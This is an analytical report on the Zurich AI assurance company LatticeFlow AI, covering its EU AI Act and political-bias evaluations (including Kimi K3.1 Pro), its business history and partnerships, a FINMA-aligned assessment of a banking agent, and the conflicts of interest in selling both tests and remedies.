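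At the launch, chief executive Petar Tsankov said that Atlas maps "every requirement to an executable, technical evaluation". Less than two years earlier, he had co-written the paper that found no way to measure corrigibility or explainability. The two statements are easier to reconcile because LatticeFlow AI listed only Article 15 of the Act at launch. That article covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and is probably the easiest part to test. The company's website now also lists Article 50, on disclosing and marking AI output. The Atlas page describes this as coverage of "the EU AI Act", which could mislead a buyer. Much of the Act concerns documentation, human oversight and risk management, and testing outputs cannot settle whether those requirements are met.

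Customers of LatticeFlow's managed service decide which frameworks and risk thresholds apply, according to the company's announcement, carried in the job site Simplify's *LatticeFlow AI*. That is reasonable for a company managing its own risks, but for an outsider, a pass means that the system has met a limit set by its owner.

### Political bias and the Kimi test

LatticeFlow AI's political bias framework, which is not based on a law, compares Chinese, American and European models on seven political topics. The company's September 2026 press release, *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates*, presents it as the first independent framework of its kind. The first round included Chinese models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, MiniMax and Kimi families. LatticeFlow found that they leaned towards Chinese political positions and that this lean had grown over the preceding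 months.

LatticeFlow infers the political alignment of language models from the individual claims on which their responses differ. Asked about Taiwan, for example, one group of models might call it a province of China while another describes its elected government, and that difference would help separate the two groups. Many tests of political bias label positions in advance or have another language model judge the answers, but with this method nobody has to decide beforehand which statements count as Chinese or Western. The score only shows where a model stands among the models tested, so a different selection could shift the scale. It also does not show whether a claim is true.

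On 29 October 2026, LatticeFlow AI published its test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, under the title *Kimi K3.1 Pro Breaks the Chinese AI Bias Pattern. But There's a Catch*. On questions about Taiwan, Hong Kong and the South China Sea, the model scored −0.200, making it the only Chinese model in the evaluation to score among GPT, Claude, Gemma and Mistral. Six months earlier, its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, had been the most China-aligned of all the models on the same topic.

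Kimi K3.1 Pro's overall score was close to neutral, but its answers were inconsistent. Most resembled those of Western models, though on Chinese politics it occasionally switched to very short replies that leaned towards China. An average can easily hide such replies. If nine answers score −0.1 each and the tenth scores +0.9, the average is 0, the same as if all ten had been neutral, but a user who asks the tenth question gets a strongly slanted reply. The company's advice to look at individual responses is sound, and it applies just as much to COMPL-AI's averages.

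LatticeFlow suggested that the pattern might come from distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's output. It added that the results are compatible with this explanation but do not establish it. It cited Kolibri, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, as a possible parallel. Kolibri's training data came partly from Chinese models, but its developers took steps against inherited bias, and it was in the Western group.

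Vals AI, another company that tests language models, studied the same question with a different definition. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports the study, which used hundreds of free-response questions in several languages. Vals counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, portrays the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective or sides with government authority on questions of values. This definition sets the standard in advance, which LatticeFlow avoids doing. Ozerov found mixed results, with some Chinese models openly criticising the government. GLM-5.3 Flash, for instance, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

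This is consistent with LatticeFlow's finding, because a model can criticise the government and still lean further towards Beijing than GPT or Claude does. But it shows that "Chinese models are biased" is too crude a basis for deciding which model to buy.

A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. Lim and Rottger (2026) compiled 36,000 prompts on 60 political issues from American and Chinese news to compare the effects of the prompt's language and the model's country of origin. Language had the larger effect on issues concerning China, especially sovereignty and human rights. Taiwan, Hong Kong and the South China Sea are such issues, so a score from one language may not hold for users who write in another.

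### What happens after an update

The change from Kimi K2.6 to K3.1 Pro is also good evidence that a model's scores do not carry over when it is updated. LatticeFlow draws this conclusion and warns customers not to rely on evaluations of earlier versions. The lab's proofs have the same limit, since a certificate holds only for the exact weights the verifier analysed. A company that trains its own image classifier decides when those weights change, but the provider usually decides for a company that rents a language model over the internet.

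LatticeFlow's answer is to repeat its tests, which it markets as "continuous" risk control. "Continuous" could mean that software monitors a system while real users are using it, or that the company reruns its tests at intervals. GetAIGovernance, a site that compares such products, raised this question in a July 2026 commentary and advised buyers to ask how often the tests run on a live agent and what triggers a new run.

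The company has not said outright whether its software monitors constantly or repeats tests, but its descriptions mostly suggest repeated tests. In the managed service, customers choose the "assessment frequency", which would make little sense if the software monitored constantly. Tsankov said that the platform "runs the assessments continuously rather than once", which also fits repeated testing. The commentary likewise described the platform's monitoring as rerunning checks when models, data or threats change.

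With monthly tests, a chatbot could give bad answers for four weeks before anyone at LatticeFlow noticed, if its underlying model changed the day after a test. More frequent tests would shorten that gap but require more computing. Watching live conversations could reveal a failure sooner, but only after a user had run into it. A scheduled test with deliberately hostile prompts can find some failures before any user does.

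## LatticeFlow's business and the AI assurance industry in Zurich

LatticeFlow first worked on models that read images and only later turned to language models. Petar Tsankov, Pavol Bielik, Martin Vechev and Andreas Krause started the company in Zurich in 2020. It was incorporated that July, according to Top 100 Swiss Startups' *Top 100 2025* (2025). The founders wanted to help companies whose models did well in the laboratory but failed in use. ETH Zurich gave the example of a driver assistance system that misreads a stop sign because the sun is shining into the camera. Talks with more than 100 companies persuaded the founders to automate the search for such faults, according to swiss.tech's *Quality control for AI*.

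Vechev brought the lab's research on verification. Krause, also a professor of computer science at ETH, headed the new ETH AI Center and had co-directed the Swiss Data Science Center, which promotes the use of AI in science and industry. Bielik became chief technology officer. His ETH doctorate covered machine learning and programming languages, according to MLOps Community's *Model Blind Spot Discovery for Better Models* (2023). Tsankov, the chief executive, had already helped start another company.

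Sources disagree about which company that was, but it was ChainSecurity, which audits smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain and can move money automatically). Zonebourse's *Petar Tsankov* lists him as one of its four founders, with Vechev, Arthur Gervais and Hubert Ritzdorf. Startupticker and S-GE, the Swiss export promotion agency, also link Tsankov to ChainSecurity and only Vechev to DeepCode, though both relied on a press release. The two companies are easy to confuse because Vechev co-founded both and both changed owners in 2020.

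### Blind spots in image models

LatticeFlow's first product looked for blind spots, which are groups of similar images on which a model does badly. A model's average accuracy can hide them. Suppose a model inspects 10,000 pictures of railway track, 200 of which show snow. If it is right on 97% of the ordinary pictures and 40% of the snowy ones, its overall accuracy is still almost 96%, so an engineer who sees only that figure would not notice the problem with snow.

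The product automatically searched for such groups and then helped engineers repair the model. It also searched collections of millions of images for wrong labels, poor-quality pictures and biases, according to FF News' *LatticeFlow Secures $12 Million to Eliminate AI Data and Model Blind Spots*. The repair method was "targeted data augmentation", which generally means training the model on additional or altered images of the kind it gets wrong.

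Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) was one of LatticeFlow's first customers. It wanted to photograph the rails from a train and use AI models to find defects, so that fewer people would have to inspect tracks in dangerous places. The models had to cope with raindrops, snow and scratches on the lens, according to LatticeFlow AI's *Siemens and Swiss Federal Railways collaborate with LatticeFlow to automate inspection*. LatticeFlow, ETH and Siemens planned to test SBB's models, improve them if necessary and study how railway safety standards apply to AI. LatticeFlow gave no results, so the case doesn't show how well its product worked.

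The head of AI at another customer, Athena AI, said in a press release from LatticeFlow (2023) that fixing the errors the product had found led to "23% increased accuracy for some challenging classes in one of our models". This is weak evidence, because the customer chose which classes to mention and the figure could be relative or in percentage points. An accuracy of 50%, for example, would rise to 61.5% if the increase is relative, or to 73% if it is in percentage points.

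LatticeFlow's commercial product does not seem to have used the lab's proofs. According to swiss.tech, the company's concept and first tools came from work at the SRI Lab in 2017. Startupticker gives the same year for ERAN, the lab's verifier, so those early tools may have been ERAN. But the company described the product as finding and fixing errors, and did not mention proving anything. Proofs would also have been a poor fit, because they need an exact description of every permitted change, and nobody has a formula for how snow changes a picture of a rail. A blind-spot search only needs pictures with snow in them, though it can't find a fault that none of the pictures reveals.

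Other founders did try to sell verification. Safe Intelligence, an Imperial College London spin-off, raised £4.15 million for software that uses verification techniques from the college's computing department, according to Silverman's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*.

### From image models to governance

In January 2021, LatticeFlow announced its first funding, $2.8 million from the venture capital firms btov and Global Founders Capital. INSAIT's *LatticeFlow* correctly calls this seed funding, though Startupticker called it a Series B, a label for a much later stage. In 2022, Atlantic Bridge and OpenOcean led a $12 million Series A round, which brought the total to $14.8 million.

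Innosuisse, the Swiss Innovation Agency, then contributed about $3 million of public money, which LatticeFlow AI (2024) announced in October 2024. The agency had chosen 33 projects from 373 applications. That month the company also began to say it had raised "over $17 million" from investors, for instance when it announced its KPMG partnership (LatticeFlow AI, 2024). The two rounds and the public money add up to $17.8 million, so the company may have counted the agency as an investor. Simplify still lists only the two rounds, and reports 11 to 50 employees.

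By then the business had changed. In December 2023 LatticeFlow announced a partnership with CertifAI, a joint venture of the accounting firm PwC and the testing company DEKRA. CertifAI wanted to use LatticeFlow's tests of data quality and robustness when certifying AI systems. The agreement with KPMG Switzerland followed in October 2024, the month COMPL-AI came out. KPMG would advise clients on managing AI risk and use LatticeFlow's software for the technical tests. One priority was deepfakes, which can defeat banks' online identity checks.

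The timing suggests a commercial reason for the change. The AI Act had entered into force that summer, and companies were increasingly renting language models instead of training their own. A company that rents a model can't fix the model's training data, but it may still have to show a regulator or a customer how its system behaves. In September 2025 LatticeFlow AI (2025) introduced AI GO!, a platform for risk and compliance teams, while its blind-spot product had been for engineers.

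A company can only test the AI systems it knows about, and employees often use tools that nobody has approved. In January 2026 LatticeFlow bought AI Sonar, a Dublin company whose software finds this "shadow AI" on a customer's machines and in the cloud. LatticeFlow AI (2026) did not give a price. LatticeFlow also gained a team of engineers in Dublin, and Paul Mansfield, formerly chief technology officer of AI Sonar's parent company, took charge of the combined engineering group.

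In March LatticeFlow partnered with the business software company SAP and put its platform on the SAP Store, according to TechIntelPro's *LatticeFlow AI Partners with SAP to Enable Enterprise AI Risk Control* (2026). The partnership gives LatticeFlow a way to reach SAP's many customers, but it does not prove that the tests are good. SAP's store listing, *Measure and manage AI risk across the entire AI lifecycle*, makes the publisher solely responsible for the accuracy of the information on security and compliance.

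The platform that LatticeFlow AI (2026) launched in July combines the search for AI systems with testing and risk management. The company named SAP, the Swiss energy company Axpo and the financial software company Unique AI as users. The Risk Center, launched in September, adds a service in which LatticeFlow's specialists run the tests for a customer, interpret the results in regular reports and suggest what to do about them. Tsankov said that a customer could have its first system under control "in a matter of weeks". The service should suit companies without their own specialists, but Simplify points out that such work is harder to scale than software and lowers profit margins. Simplify also warns that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services could add similar tools to products that customers already use.

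LatticeFlow describes nearly all of these products as a first. It calls AI GO! the first platform for deep technical assessments of any AI system, says its purchase of AI Sonar created the first "end-to-end, evidence-based" governance solution, and calls the Risk Center the first managed service for AI governance. Each claim depends on how narrowly the company defines the category.

In June 2026, LatticeFlow AI said in a press release that its inclusion in the Magic Quadrant, a comparison of suppliers by the analyst firm Gartner, confirmed its approach. The release includes Gartner's disclaimer that it endorses no supplier and that its publications are opinions. LatticeFlow also names SAP and KPMG in the release as organisations that trust it, but both are its business partners and so are not disinterested references.

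### The lab's other spin-offs

The SRI Lab counts six spin-offs, including LatticeFlow. Of the other five, only Invariant Labs works on making AI systems safer for their users.

| Company | Business | Buyer | Assures AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCode | Finds defects in source code | Snyk, 2020 | No |
| ChainSecurity | Audits smart contracts | PwC Switzerland took on its team, 2020 | No |
| Invariant Labs | Secures AI agents | Snyk, 2025 | Yes |
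| NetFabric | Applies AI to computer systems | None | No |
| LogicStar | Builds AI agents that repair bugs | None | No |

DeepCode is probably the biggest commercial success of the six. According to INSAIT, the Snyk product that grew out of it brings in more than $100 million a year, several times what LatticeFlow has raised in total. Boris Paskalev and Veselin Raychev, who ran DeepCode, later founded LogicStar with Mark Niklas Müller and Vechev, who is an adviser there.

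ChainSecurity is the closest precedent for LatticeFlow because it was already selling assurance, though for blockchain programs. It had completed more than 75 audits by the time PwC Switzerland (2020) announced that the team was joining the firm. CoinDesk's *PwC Switzerland Incorporates ChainSecurity Team to Expand Blockchain Audit Tools* described the seven engineers' move as an acquisition in all but name. ChainSecurity has since become a separate company again and calls itself a PwC Switzerland spin-off in *Institutional Clients & Enterprise*. So Tsankov and Vechev knew both the auditing business and one of the large accounting firms before they started LatticeFlow. That experience may have helped them win partners like KPMG and CertifAI.

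### How far the lab shaped the local industry

The lab's influence is easiest to document through people. Its researchers founded LatticeFlow and Invariant Labs, and some of its former students work at LatticeFlow. One is Gregory Bonaert, an engineer who co-wrote a 2021 paper from the lab on proving the robustness of transformers. The circle of people involved is also quite small. LatticeFlow AI's team page lists Paskalev, the former head of DeepCode, among its investors and advisers.

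Several other Zurich companies in the field began outside the SRI Lab. Daedalean, which develops machine learning for aircraft, was founded in 2016, two years before the lab published its first neural network verifier. Its co-founder Luuk van Dijk had worked at Google and SpaceX. David Haber worked at Daedalean before he co-founded Lakera, which protects language model applications from attacks. The security company Check Point agreed to buy Lakera in 2025. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, came out of ETH, but its founders included the astrophysicist Kevin Schawinski and Ce Zhang, who led a different computer science group. Being in the same city is not evidence that the lab shaped these companies' products, though people who work there may well know its papers.

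The lab's methods have spread less widely than its people. The clearest example of a method spreading is COMPL-AI, the lab's joint project with LatticeFlow. LatticeFlow built its governance business on the same idea, and its partnerships with KPMG and CertifAI could bring the approach to accounting firms and certifiers. But the announcements describe what the partners intended, and it is unclear how many audits resulted. The lab became known for its proofs, but these seem to have had little effect on what Zurich's assurance companies sell.

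Events are even weaker evidence. In September 2025 LatticeFlow and ETH hosted a conference on trustworthy AI with speakers from EY, KPMG and Microsoft. Speakers at a later LatticeFlow AI event, *Agentic AI in Production*, included people from the ETH AI Center, the consultancy Accenture and the private bank Julius Bär. These people clearly know one another, but speaking at the same event doesn't show that any of them changed how they test AI.

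### A banking assistant and FINMA's principles

In December 2024 the Swiss financial regulator FINMA published guidance on how banks, insurers and other firms it supervises should manage the risks of AI. FINMA expects them to test a system before use, monitor it afterwards and be able to explain its output, according to Mondaq. It also expects people independent of the developers to check each model, to an extent that depends on its importance. LatticeFlow AI points out in *Turning AI Governance Principles into Evidence for Agentic AI in Banking* that FINMA does not prescribe how to carry out the tests.

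In February 2026, LatticeFlow and Unique AI presented what they call the first "FINMA-aligned technical blueprint". LatticeFlow tested Unique AI's Investment Insights Agent, which helps bank advisers find stocks that match a client's wishes. The agent searches fact sheets and other documents, gives reasons for each stock and drafts an email to the client. LatticeFlow AI's *Investment Insights Agent AI Assessment* (2026) describes the method in detail.

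The testers connected to the agent at three levels. They could ask it questions like an ordinary user, see which passages it had used for an answer, and read the underlying documents to generate new test questions. The questions covered seven kinds of task. Some required one fact from a text or a table, and harder ones involved a calculation, a particular period or several documents.

To mark an answer, the method breaks it into claims, which are single statements that can be true or false. In one of LatticeFlow's examples, the correct answer contains three claims: Microsoft's return on equity is 38.8%, ABB's is 28.6%, and Microsoft's is higher. If the agent replied only that Microsoft's was higher, at 38.8%, it would cover two of the three. The testers can also check whether each claim in the agent's answer has support in the correct answer or in the passages the agent retrieved. This can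 reveal an invented figure that a reader might miss in an otherwise good answer.

The method is sensible, but the published result gives little detail. LatticeFlow assessed the agent for inadequate testing, insufficient monitoring, lack of explainability and lack of reproducibility. It gave the agent the status "comply" on all four risks but published no scores, so a reader can't tell whether the agent gets 99% or 80% of its figures right. "Comply" means that the system enables a bank to meet FINMA's requirements, not that the bank meets them. LatticeFlow left each bank to set its own pass marks, because they depend on how much risk the bank accepts. It also excluded the bank's own data and internal rules from the assessment.

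LatticeFlow AI's press release, *First FINMA-Aligned Technical Blueprint Sets a New Standard to Govern Agentic AI* (2026), makes the work sound broader than it is. It mentions uses such as checks on new customers and money-laundering detection, but the assessment covers only the investment agent. It also names Pictet, Julius Bär and BNP Paribas as users of Unique AI's technology that "can now apply" the blueprint, which does not mean they have done so.

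None of this influenced the rules themselves. FINMA published its guidance more than a year before the blueprint appeared, and LatticeFlow does not claim that the regulator endorsed or adopted its tests. COMPL-AI likewise interprets an AI Act that was already law. If banks or supervisors treated such tests as the normal way to show compliance, the company would have real power over what the rules mean in practice, but there is no good evidence that this has happened yet.

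### Who pays for the test

LatticeFlow calls its work on the investment agent an "independent, third-party" assessment. It developed the blueprint with Unique AI, whose product it was testing, and presents Unique AI as a customer. It did not disclose in the assessment who had paid for it. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but the law restricts what else those auditors may sell them. AI assurance is a young industry and has few such restrictions.

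LatticeFlow also sells remedies for the problems it finds. Its blind-spot product did this openly, which was mostly harmless when the customer was an engineering team that wanted a better model. The arrangement matters more when the customer wants to show the result to a regulator. At the launch of the Risk Center, Tsankov said that the company's experts had been "setting up AI risk frameworks and technical controls inside enterprises", after which its platform runs the tests. In such cases LatticeFlow is partly checking its own work. It is under pressure to give a clean report to customers eager to launch a product, but it also gains from finding faults because it sells the remedies.

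A similar problem affects LatticeFlow's published evaluations. The company worked with SambaNova on a study of the security of open models. Business Wire carried the conclusion that open models with suitable safeguards can match or exceed the security of closed ones. That may be true, but SambaNova had an obvious interest in the answer because it sells computing services for running open models.

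The founders' university posts also complicate LatticeFlow's advertising claim that it is "backed by ETH Zurich". When the company opened its Sofia office next to INSAIT, Vechev praised the decision in his role as the institute's architect, although he was also a LatticeFlow co-founder. He has a leading role or a founder's interest at ETH, INSAIT and LatticeFlow, so a buyer should not count their names on COMPL-AI as three separate endorsements.

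Some safeguards exist. Neither professor sits on LatticeFlow's board, which consists of Tsankov, Bielik, two investors and an outside chairman, though Krause is the company's scientific adviser. Their interest is public because ETH named both professors as founders when it announced the first investment. However, ETH did not describe any rules for separating their roles. For the Unique AI assessment, LatticeFlow used only interfaces available to any bank that buys the system, and it stated that the result was not a certification.

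The company also promotes its tests as repeatable and traceable. LatticeFlow AI's *Control AI Risk in the Agentic World* promises "independent evidence" and says that every governance decision links back to a technical result. Traceability and repeatability make mistakes easier to catch, but they don't remove the conflict of interest, because the company can still choose easy questions. LatticeFlow also advises each bank to test the agent again on its own data, which is a more useful protection. A bank that does this with questions and pass marks chosen by neither LatticeFlow nor Unique AI doesn't have to take either company's word for the result.
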